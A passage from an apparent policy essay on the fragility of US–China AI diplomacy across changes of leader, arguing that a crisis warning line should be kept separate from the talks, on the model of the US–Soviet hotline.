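A change of leader has already interrupted AI diplomacy once. The dialogue of May 2024 did not meet again in Biden's remaining eight months, and Trump was in office for another sixteen months before he and Xi agreed to replace it. The new arrangement began at Trump's direction and rests on published summaries, which a successor could ignore without withdrawing from anything. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, says in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggests an effort to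 make the relationship less dependent on Trump and Xi. That is a reasonable reading of the September texts, but those contacts can continue only if the next president allows them.

The governments could at least separate the warning line from the talks. The American–Soviet hotline stayed open after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much of the rest of the relationship broke down. If the warning line had its own staff and standing orders, either country could cancel a round of the dialogue in protest and still answer a warning.
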